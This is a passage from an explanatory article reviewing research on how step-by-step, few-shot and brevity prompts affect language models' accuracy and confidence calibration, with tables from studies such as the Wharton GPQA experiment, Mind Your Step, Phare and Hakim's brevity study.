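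StrategyQA and MuSR, which includes murder mysteries, were exceptions. Ten of the 14 models improved significantly on StrategyQA, and six did on MuSR. Both tests were designed to require several steps. These gains fit the account in which steps help a model combine facts that rarely appear together, although the gains were much less widespread than in mathematics.

Sprague and colleagues tested whether working step by step helps models plan a solution or carry it out. They had models turn math problems into short computer programs, which served as plans. The model then either answered straight from its plan or worked through it step by step, or a Python interpreter ran the program. Having a plan accounted for only part of the improvement over direct answers, and the models usually needed to work through it to score well. Running the program was more accurate than either alternative in most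 cases. The paper describes chain of thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to software built for such problems, so a chatbot that can run code should generally use it for calculations.

The small average gain on other tasks probably overstates the benefit of the step-by-step prompt, because writing out steps also uses more computation. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give direct answers the same amount of computation, for example by combining the model's answers to several prompts. The large gains in their experiments are relative to a baseline in which the model was instructed to answer immediately. Most people never give that instruction, which prevents a model from writing steps it might have written anyway.

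### The Wharton experiment

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, the Wharton study by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), used 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from the GPQA Diamond test. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another added "Think step by step." The default prompt asked for neither steps nor a direct answer, as in ordinary use, and also left out the required answer format.

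The researchers asked each question 25 times for every combination of model and prompt, which produced 4,950 answers per combination. Besides the average score, they counted how many questions a model passed at three standards: 100% (all 25 answers correct), 90% (at least 23), and 51% (at least 13).

Five of the eight models had no built-in reasoning. The step-by-step prompt raised the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%, compared with direct answers. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain, 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were in between.

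At the 100% standard, which requires a model to answer a question correctly every time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three models got significantly worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, 17.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also got worse, although it had gained the most on average.

Average accuracy can rise while perfect scores fall, because a single wrong answer in 25 attempts fails a question at the 100% standard. A model with a 98% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 60% chance of doing so 25 times in a row (0.98²⁵). Suppose a model answering directly always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong. It scores 50% both on average and at the 100% standard. Suppose that with steps, it gets the first half right 98% of the time and the second half 30% of the time. Its average rises to 64%, but it passes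 only about 30% of the questions at the 100% standard. Meincke and colleagues conclude that steps helped with difficult questions but introduced occasional errors on easy ones.

Someone who asks a hard question once should therefore care mainly about the average, while a company that runs the same routine question thousands of times may care more about the strict standard. By that standard, the step-by-step prompt would have been the wrong choice for three of these five models.

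When given the default prompt, models usually wrote a short chain of thought before answering. Meincke and colleagues found that requesting steps had little effect on models that already did this unasked. Much of the measured gain over direct answers therefore seems to arise because forbidding steps lowers accuracy, rather than because requesting them improves answers to an ordinary question. The more useful advice from this comparison is to avoid demanding an answer alone when the question is hard.

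The other three models had built-in reasoning, and for them the request did very little:

| Reasoning model | Change in average score | Notable changes at the stricter standards |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | +2.9% | None |
| o4-mini | +3.1% | +5.6% at the 51% standard |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3% | −13.1% at 100%, −7.1% at 90% |

The request also made these models take 20–80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds more per question. Ordinary models took 35–600% longer than they did to answer directly, or about 5 to 15 seconds more. The percentage increase was sometimes larger for ordinary models because they answer directly so quickly. These figures all come from one multiple-choice test, so they are weak evidence about open-ended questions or writing tasks.

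### Worked examples on newer models

Pushkin and colleagues also compared prompts with and without the sentence, but on GSM8K and with smaller models. In the unprompted condition, the model saw only the math problem and could answer in any form. The last column of this table gives each model's best score across prompts containing one to 16 examples from GSM8K's training problems.

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with dataset examples |
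|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |

Adding "think step by step" helped Llama most. Llama had begun its solution to the orange-drink problem with a wrong answer, so an instruction that puts the steps first could make a real difference. Mathstral, the math specialist, and Qwen, which was already strong at these problems, gained little.

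With few-shot CoT, the technique that started this line of research, Qwen did slightly worse and Mathstral almost 10 points worse than when given the problem alone. Pushkin and colleagues argue that examples show a model how to lay out a solution but also distract it by pushing it to copy their style and format. A model that already writes good solutions doesn't need the guidance but is still distracted.

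They tested this idea by replacing the dataset's examples with solutions the models had written themselves. With solutions written in response to the step-by-step sentence, scores reached 85.5% for Mathstral and 91.6% for Qwen. The problems still came from the same training set, so the style of the solutions appears to matter a good deal. Mathstral still did no better than with the sentence alone.

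These models are small by current standards and all date from 2024, and GSM8K is a single test. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on both GSM8K and MATH. They chose examples in several ways, including at random, by similarity to the question and by complexity. For recent strong models, the examples mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still improved with examples, which fits the results from 2022.

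The stronger models seem to have made little use of the examples' content. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", the largest Qwen2.5 model scored about as well as before. Because every prompt in these experiments also included an instruction to reason step by step, the results show that examples add little to that instruction but don't measure the effect of the instruction itself.

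### Scoring faults that hid correct answers

Cheng and colleagues also found out why other researchers had seen a benefit from examples on GSM8K. Popular open-source scoring programs took the last number in a reply as the model's answer. But the models often put their final answer in a marked box, as instructed, and sometimes wrote other numbers after it. If a model solved the orange-drink problem, put 15 in the box and then wrote "out of 24 liters", the program would record 24 and mark the reply wrong.

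This fault mainly affected prompts without examples, because examples taught the models to end with the number. Few-shot prompts consistently beat zero-shot CoT until Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box. Zero-shot CoT then scored higher, so the examples had improved the format of the answers but not the reasoning.

Pushkin and colleagues found a more extreme version of this problem. They showed Qwen one example from the dataset, then had a program look for its final answers in the dataset's own format, and it scored 3.0%. When they asked the model to state its final number for the same solutions, it scored 86.9%, so nearly all the failures had come from the format.

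Errors of this size are larger than most gains that people now attribute to prompts. A comparison of two prompts is hard to trust unless the researchers have checked that they can read the answers equally well under both.

### Why the gain shrank

One reason for the smaller gains is that models have less room to improve on the old tests. A model that scores 88.6% can't gain 30 points. Comparing the share of wrong answers that the sentence removed allows for this. Kojima and colleagues' model got 89.6% of GSM8K wrong without the sentence and 59.3% with it, so the sentence removed about a third of the errors. For Llama-3.1-8B it removed 43%, a larger share than in 2022, even though the gain in points was half as big.

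The share was 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 14% for Mathstral-7B, so limited room for improvement doesn't explain everything. The other likely reason is that these two models already wrote most of the steps unprompted, so adding the sentence changed less. The calculation is rough, since the problems a strong model still gets wrong may be ones that more steps can't fix.

Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with *QuantumBench*, a test with more room for improvement, where no ordinary model scored above 80%. It has 769 questions from university courses on quantum science, each with eight possible answers. About three-quarters require algebra, the type of work where Sprague and colleagues found large gains. Yet when Minami and colleagues used zero-shot CoT on ten models without built-in reasoning, accuracy rose for many of them but generally not by much.

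GPT-4.1 gained the most, but it also became considerably more expensive to run because it wrote much longer solutions. Many older models with low scores improved only slightly. Minami and colleagues suggest that these models could not use the extra steps. Small models failed in a similar way in 2022. Although some models failed because they did not write out the steps, others may not have known enough quantum physics.

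The same benchmark shows that reasoning before the answer still helps. When Minami and colleagues increased reasoning in models that have a setting for it, accuracy consistently improved. It was markedly lower at the "minimal" setting, and even moving to "low" raised it substantially. In these models, the setting does much of what adding "think step by step" did in 2022. A user who wants more reasoning on a hard problem can therefore raise the setting if the software allows it.

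### Developers' advice

OpenAI advised against the instruction even before o3 and o4-mini. According to VentureBeat, the documentation for o1, its first reasoning model, told developers to keep prompts simple and avoid chain-of-thought prompts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also warned o-series users against "boomer prompts", apparently meaning overly detailed or outdated ones. The small gains for o3-mini and o4-mini in the Wharton experiment suggest that the instruction did little harm to their accuracy, but support the view that it was mostly a waste of time.

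In its guidance for GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired result, how to judge success and what form the output should take, and advises against step-by-step process guidance "unless the exact path matters." OpenAI is warning against dictating the steps, as in "first convert everything to dollars, then subtract the tax." "Think step by step" is slightly different because it leaves the model free to choose its own method. A user still has good reason to specify the order of calculation if a tax rule requires one.

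The newest models in the experiments above date from 2025, so those results can't confirm the advice for GPT-5.5. They do suggest that "think step by step" is most likely to remain useful on calculations and logic problems, with a model that has no built-in reasoning and tends to answer before showing its work. Asking for the steps can also help a reader check the calculation, even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

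## Where step-by-step prompting lowers accuracy or distorts confidence

On some tasks, a model gets more answers wrong when it writes out steps. In one test, GPT-4o had to judge whether a string of letters followed a hidden pattern. It was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% of the time when it reasoned first. Researchers have also found lower accuracy on tasks involving face recognition, medical records and instructions that require an exact format. Writing out steps can also raise the probability a model assigns to its answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

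### Tasks on which deliberation harms people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to predict where step-by-step prompting would hurt performance. People usually do better when they think a problem through in words, but psychologists have found exceptions. For example, describing a face can make it harder to recognize afterwards. Liu and colleagues grouped these exceptions into six kinds and adapted a representative study of each for language models. They also added more problems, expanding the face study from one problem to 500.

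They expected models to share only some of these weaknesses. People and models both find it hard to describe fine differences between faces, but models don't have a person's limited short-term memory. Step-by-step prompting made models clearly worse on three of the six tasks.

The letter test used artificial grammars, which are small sets of rules that generate strings of letters. The model saw 15 valid strings and had to judge whether a new one was valid, so guessing would be right half the time. People can learn to recognize valid strings without being able to state the rules, and in some studies they did worse when told to look for rules.

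| Model | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

The largest gap involved o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which scored 57.7% on a subset of 440 problems. GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same problems when answering directly, 36.3 points higher. Liu and colleagues couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared it with a different model, and the gap includes the effect of any other differences between the two. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points is better evidence of the effect of step-by-step prompting.

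In the face task, the model saw one image and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces matched in race, gender, age group, eye color and hair, so an ordinary description would fit all of them. All six models scored lower when prompted to reason step by step, although the drop was not statistically significant for one. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports similar losses in other visual tasks, including an average drop of 4.8% in counting objects.

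The third task was to sort ten vehicles into two classes. The model learned after each guess whether it was right, and it went through the list until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. One feature predicted the class of eight vehicles, but each vehicle had a unique license plate, so memorizing the class for each plate would give a perfect score. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned step by step, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight out of ten, the score a model would get by using only the one feature.

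Liu and colleagues think that reasoning in words pushes a model toward simple, easily stated rules, even when relying on a pattern or past cases would work better. They tested this on the vehicle task by telling the model to match license plates. The model then did as well with steps as without them, so the lower accuracy came from the rule it had chosen, not from writing out steps. Similar guidance on the letter test closed less than half of the gap. The explanation is less certain there, perhaps because no short instruction captures the pattern.

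### Where the comparison with people failed

The other three tasks showed no consistent harm. One involved noticing when two statements contradict each other, which people do worse after explaining how both could be true. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of such statements, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the logic in its training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model without steps, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.

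In another task, models had to work out how much water to pour into a cup so that the water would reach the rim at the same tilt as the water in a second cup. People do better at this when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words. Step-by-step prompting made no significant difference for models, which have no experience of tilting cups to draw on.

The last task was choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of their features. People can't keep such a list in mind, but a model has all of it in its input and can add up the good and bad points. When one apartment was clearly best, step-by-step prompting raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 43% to 20%, but it often failed to return any answer after reasoning step by step.

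To check whether psychology had helped them find tasks where step-by-step prompting lowers accuracy, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' experiments. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none had a larger average loss in accuracy than theirs. Human weaknesses are therefore a useful guide to where step-by-step prompting may fail. But because Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected losses, their results don't show how often it lowers accuracy in everyday use.

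### Inferring a rule from examples

The letter test is one of many problems in which the model must work out a rule from examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models without built-in reasoning on nine sets of these problems. Some sets showed grids of symbols before and after a transformation, and others involved translating English into an artificial language. The prompts gave inputs and outputs but no worked reasoning.

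Direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate on average than step-by-step answers, a relative advantage of about 20%, which implies average accuracies of roughly 30% and 25%. The relative advantage was 42% on symbolic problems and 10% on textual ones. Sprague and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped most on symbolic problems, but most of those problems had a known procedure to carry out, whereas here the model had to discover the procedure.

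Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that the steps put hundreds of tokens between the examples and the answer, which makes the examples harder to use. To separate the effect of distance from that of reasoning, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. They also moved the model's own steps in front of the examples, which improved accuracy substantially, though direct answers were still more accurate. Distance therefore causes some of the loss, but it can't cause all of it, because on two problem sets the filler did less harm than real steps, even when the filler was longer.

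The other explanation is that models write down the wrong rule. On two problem sets, they were worse at finding the rule behind the examples than at applying the correct rule when the researchers supplied it. On MiniSCAN, a translation task, they succeeded at both finding and applying the rule on only 5.3% of problems, but answered 16.7% correctly with step-by-step prompting, so they must often have reached the right answer despite having the wrong rule. Zheng and colleagues infer that a model still recognizes the pattern directly while it reasons in words, and that a mistaken rule interferes with this. This explanation fits the results, but it is harder to test than the effect of distance.

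Built-in reasoning didn't solve the problem. On three of the sets, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without built-in reasoning, averaged 26.5% by answering directly. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored 18.7% and 13.5%.

### Reading clinical records

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosing a disease and extracting events from a patient's notes. 82 of the models scored lower when the prompt asked for steps before the answer than when it asked for the answer directly.

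The strongest models' scores fell slightly, with Gemini 2.5 Flash going from 44.8 to 43.3 points and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B lost 8.7 points. Thirteen models improved, none by more than 2.2 points. The score combines accuracy with measures such as word overlap, so a loss of one point doesn't mean one more wrong answer in a hundred.

For reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which lost 2.1 points, the experiment compared built-in reasoning with and without a request for steps. Badly formatted replies may also explain part of the loss among weaker models. Wu and colleagues limited one analysis to models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time when asked for steps, which suggests that some others did not.

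Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to errors that build up in longer chains and steps that stray from the facts in the record. When they grouped each model's replies by length, the loss from step-by-step prompting was larger for longer chains, growing from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o. Direct answers to the same questions worsened much less, so difficult records alone can't explain the trend. But a model may also write more because it has already misunderstood the record.

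Wu and colleagues also used o3 to check four models' reasoning chains for mistakes on three tasks, and a clinical expert reviewed a sample of its judgements. o3 flagged unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and in 23% to 28% of the other models' chains. Some chains treated a patient's past illness as a current one, which could easily lead to a wrong diagnosis later. Lanham and colleagues showed that an error planted in a chain can carry through to the answer, but Wu and colleagues ran no comparable test, such as correcting a false statement in the chain to see whether that corrected the answer.

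### Following exact instructions

IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a minimum number of words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, ran it with and without a prompt for steps. These are some of their results:

| Model | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 77.3% |
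| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% |

Mixtral was the only model that improved. On ComplexBench, where the instructions combine several conditions, every model got worse.

Li and colleagues read the replies and found that step-by-step reasoning often helped with structure. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat the user's request before naming a fashion company, and it did so only when it reasoned first. Reasoning did harm when the model focused on the content and neglected a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one, such as an English comment in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

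Writing out steps may make answers worse by drawing the model's attention away from the instruction. Li and colleagues measured the model's attention to the words stating the rules while it wrote its answer. This attention usually fell when there were steps, and it fell further when the steps had made the answer worse. However, attention weights always add up to one, so almost any added text will lower the share that goes to the rules. The length of the reasoning also had no meaningful correlation with success, which fits poorly with the idea that longer text dilutes the instruction more.

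Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off, keeping the prompts and weights the same. Turning reasoning on lowered the share of IFEval prompts passed by 0.55 to 3.52 points, depending on the model's size. The net change was small because 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail, but switches in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

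Reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on rules about counting and overall structure, but lowered it by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, where one stray comma is enough to fail. Much of that loss seems to come from longer answers, which offer more chances for a mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points, although this excluded the cases where reasoning had changed the length most.

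Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, and doing so could have exaggerated the contrast. But the same groups showed the same pattern in four Hunyuan models from Tencent. Those models did as well or better overall with reasoning on, because they gained so much on counting and structure.

Reasoning can still lower newer models' accuracy on exact tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, and Qwen3.6-27B did worse on it with reasoning on than off when the prompt contained one example. For Gemma4-31B, turning reasoning on or off made almost no difference on the four tasks where its accuracy was nearly perfect.

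Comparisons of this kind also depend on what counts as a direct answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) distinguishes several ways to get one, from turning off the reasoning setting to starting the reply with "The answer is" so that the model can only complete it. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models sometimes keep reasoning even when prompted to answer directly. An experiment may then underestimate the effect of step-by-step reasoning because its direct-answer condition also includes some.

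### When more reasoning makes things worse

The same survey reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as a reasoning model's chain of thought gets longer. Hard problems tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides stronger evidence from questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was also associated with failure on these questions, and limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem.

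*StemBind* (2026) compared direct answers with reasoning in ten pairs on abstract visual puzzles. Two of its three scores fell in every pair, although reasoning used 10 to 25 times as many tokens. Some responses showed what the paper calls correspondence drift, which seems to mean losing track of which parts of the puzzle match. There were 13.8 cases per 100 items in direct replies, 15.1 in the shortest third of the reasoning traces and 30.4 in the longest third. This pattern is consistent with errors building up along the chain, but the researchers didn't control how long each trace was.

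Researchers disagree about why step-by-step reasoning can lower accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that the limit is how much a model's attention can handle, rather than a risk of error at each step that depends on the step's difficulty. On ordinary common-sense questions, the explanation may be simpler. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning could lead models to abandon a correct first answer on some physics questions, although it helped them recognize what a speaker meant.

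### What calibration error measures

Steps can affect a model's confidence separately from its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and 70 are right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) applies the same comparison to answers with different levels of confidence. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

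ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The 100 answers above are all in one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, they form a second bin with no gap between accuracy and confidence, and the ECE for all 200 is 0.10.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model in this example would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

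### Higher confidence in wrong answers

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) compared direct and step-by-step answers on MMLU, using seven models without built-in reasoning. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the letter it chose. Answering step by step improved accuracy and raised confidence in all seven models, but confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

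The table gives the calibration error for five of the models. The last two columns cover only the questions where the model chose the same option with and without steps.

| Model | Direct | With steps | Same answer: direct | Same answer: with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
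| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, calibration got worse in five of the seven models and better in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On questions where the answer stayed the same, calibration got worse in all seven. Accuracy can't have changed on those questions, so the models became more confident without becoming more accurate.

This happens partly because the probability of an answer after a chain of thought is p(a | q, s), which depends on the particular chain s the model wrote. The probability shows how well the answer fits those steps, which may be wrong. Take the earlier example of a model that includes an important detail in 70% of its chains, and suppose the question has only two possible answers. The model gives the right answer a probability of 95% when it includes the detail, and gives the wrong answer 95% when it doesn't.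 If it picks the likelier answer each time, it always shows 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time.

Even poor reasoning can raise confidence. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model was asked which of four options was not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote that all four were symptoms, including bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. It then correctly chose bradycardia as the exception, with about 10 points more confidence than when it answered directly.

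### Confidence stated in words

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) got a more favorable result with a different method in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They had six reasoning models, and ordinary models from the same families, answer six sets of questions and state their confidence on a ten-level scale from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

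On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 71.8% correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, answered 72.7% correctly, with an ECE of 0.042. The small difference in accuracy can't explain the difference in ECE. The Instruct model put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence levels. The reasoning model used more of the confidence scale, though it rarely gave a confidence below 55%. On a harder set of factual questions, its ECE was still 0.195.

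Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved as reasoning models' chains of thought progressed, but not as ordinary models' did. They attribute the difference to practices such as considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Removing this kind of reasoning from the chains made calibration worse, and ordinary models became better calibrated when given examples of it. Both results are good evidence that calibration depends on the type of reasoning, not just on the model.

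This doesn't contradict the results from Fu and colleagues, who compared ordinary models with and without step-by-step reasoning and measured the probability of a single letter. Yoon and colleagues told both groups of models to reason step by step and measured the models' stated confidence. Their experiment shows the advantage of one kind of reasoning over another, but not that adding "think step by step" to a prompt makes an ordinary model's stated confidence more trustworthy.

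A model's stated confidence can also differ from its token probabilities. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' stated confidence was much higher than their accuracy, and that token probabilities only partly explained that confidence. What stated confidence measures also depends on when the user asks for it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the problem, from confidence stated after the answer, which estimates whether that answer is right. Asking "How sure are you?" at the end of a chat gets the second kind, and by then the model's input includes its own argument for the answer.

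## What a request for a short answer does to accuracy

Asking for a short answer could plausibly lower or raise accuracy. A model that writes less may leave out a necessary step or a warning that the question was mistaken, but it also has fewer chances to make a mistake. In the earlier example, a solution with ten steps, each 98% reliable, was right about 82% of the time. If five of those steps were unnecessary and the model drops them, the figure rises to about 90%. If it also drops a necessary step, it has to guess something it would otherwise have worked out.

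Two experiments on brevity instructions suggest opposite effects on accuracy. One used questions that contain false assumptions, and the other used test problems on which large models do unusually badly.

### Questions with a false premise

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested whether system prompts affect a model's resistance to misinformation. They turned stories from satirical websites such as The Onion into serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish, and gave them to 17 models without built-in reasoning. An example in their grading instructions is "What was the name of the first canine president of the US?" A model passes if it replies that it has no information about such an event, that the event never happened, or that the question is a joke, and fails if it names a dog.

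The neutral prompts contained little more than an instruction to answer the user's questions, and the concise prompts added "briefly", "in a few words" or something similar. Each model gave about 430 replies with neutral prompts and 446 with concise ones. After a correction for the number of tests, 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, did significantly worse with the concise prompts. The largest drop was 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant change.

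A model can answer the question about the canine president within a tight word limit by inventing a name, such as "Harry the Labrador". Correcting the question takes more words, because the model has to reject the premise and usually explain why. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, argues that a model told to be brief must choose between a short invention and an unhelpful refusal. That overstates the difficulty, since "No dog has been president" is only five words and would have passed. Long replies can also be false. Asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, one model wrongly named Italy and invented a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders.

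The wording of the prompts may explain part of the effect. Three of the four concise prompts in English include an instruction that the model "must answer" the question, but only one of the four neutral prompts does. This instruction could make a model less likely to reject the question, whatever the length limit.

Three language models graded the replies by majority vote. Automatic judges tend to score long answers higher, so they might have marked short replies down unfairly. To check, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 50 graded replies from each condition by hand and found three grading errors in each group. With samples this small, the true error rate in either group could be from about 1% to 17%. Judge bias is therefore unlikely to have produced the largest drops, but it could have contributed to the smaller ones.

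Phare is a project of Giskard, which sells AI testing and so benefits commercially when ordinary prompts are found to be risky. Giskard has published the code and a public set of the questions, so others can repeat the experiment.

A later version of the benchmark, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), included reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It reports that reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but no better when the false premise was in a leading question. It reports no new test of concise prompts, so the original result covers only models without built-in reasoning.

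### Problems that large models get wrong

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that asking for brevity could greatly improve accuracy. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Three small models and four large ones then answered these 115 with three kinds of prompt. The control prompts set no word limit. The brief prompts allowed under 50 words for a math problem, or a letter and one sentence for a multiple-choice question. The answer-only prompts ruled out any explanation.

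| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

The brief prompts raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. Both groups did worse with answer-only prompts than with brief ones, so a little reasoning still helped. The gap between the groups narrowed further with answer-only prompts, but only because the small models lost more accuracy than the large ones.

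Hakim argues that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much. On the 115 problems, their replies averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for small models. Hakim also read 100 of the large models' failures and classified between 41% and 82% of them, depending on the test, as long-winded faulty reasoning. This supports the explanation, although a model may also write at length because it is already failing to solve the problem.

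### How far the improvement extends

The 115 problems are only 7.7% of the total, and Hakim chose them because large models failed on them. A gain of 26.3 points on those problems would raise a large model's score on all 1,485 by about 2 points if nothing else changed. Hakim did not run the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems, where a drop of 2.2 points would cancel that gain.

Choosing problems because models failed them also exaggerates the benefit of any new prompt. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right with each of two equally good prompts, but some of the problems it misses are different. If a researcher keeps only the problems it failed with one prompt, the other will look like a large improvement. A control prompt with different wording but no word limit would have shown how much of the 26.3 points came from this effect. Hakim also acknowledges that the four large models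 were especially prone to overlong answers, and calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound.

In the three multiple-choice tests, the scoring program could also mark a correct answer wrong, because it searched each reply for a letter and the control prompt didn't ask for one. That prompt gave the question and then the word "Answer:", so a model could explain the right option in its own words and still fail. The brief prompt asked for the letter, so it changed the format of the answer as well as its length.

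| Test | Problems | Gap, control prompt | Gap, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science exams) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K (math) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

A negative gap means the large models were ahead. When the tests are weighted by their number of problems, about nine-tenths of the overall reduction came from the three multiple-choice tests, where the format also changed. The format didn't change on GSM8K, where both prompts had the model state a number, but the reversal there is based on 13 problems.

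Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen replies and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. This is more reassuring about the full experiment than about the 115 selected problems. An error rate of 1.5% would mean about 690 misread replies out of 46,035. If they were all on the selected problems, nearly one in five replies there would have been misread. Misread replies are likely to be somewhat concentrated on those problems, because a reply that the program can't read counts as a failure, and Hakim selected the problems based on failures.

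Replies were also limited to 512 tokens. The large models' median reply to the control prompts was 197 tokens, so the limit can't have affected most of them, but it could have cut off the longest before they reached an answer. Hakim doesn't report how many replies hit the limit. A fairer test would ask for a clearly marked answer in every condition and raise the limit until no reply reached it.

On BoolQ, the gap did not shrink. Hakim suggests that reading comprehension needs the elaboration that a brevity instruction removes. But the BoolQ control prompt already required an answer of only "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt allowed ten words and asked for a reason. Models often failed to follow the control instruction, and their replies averaged more than 100 tokens. Because the brief prompt allowed more text than the control, this comparison is weak evidence on whether brevity harms reading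 comprehension.

### Why the same model can gain and lose

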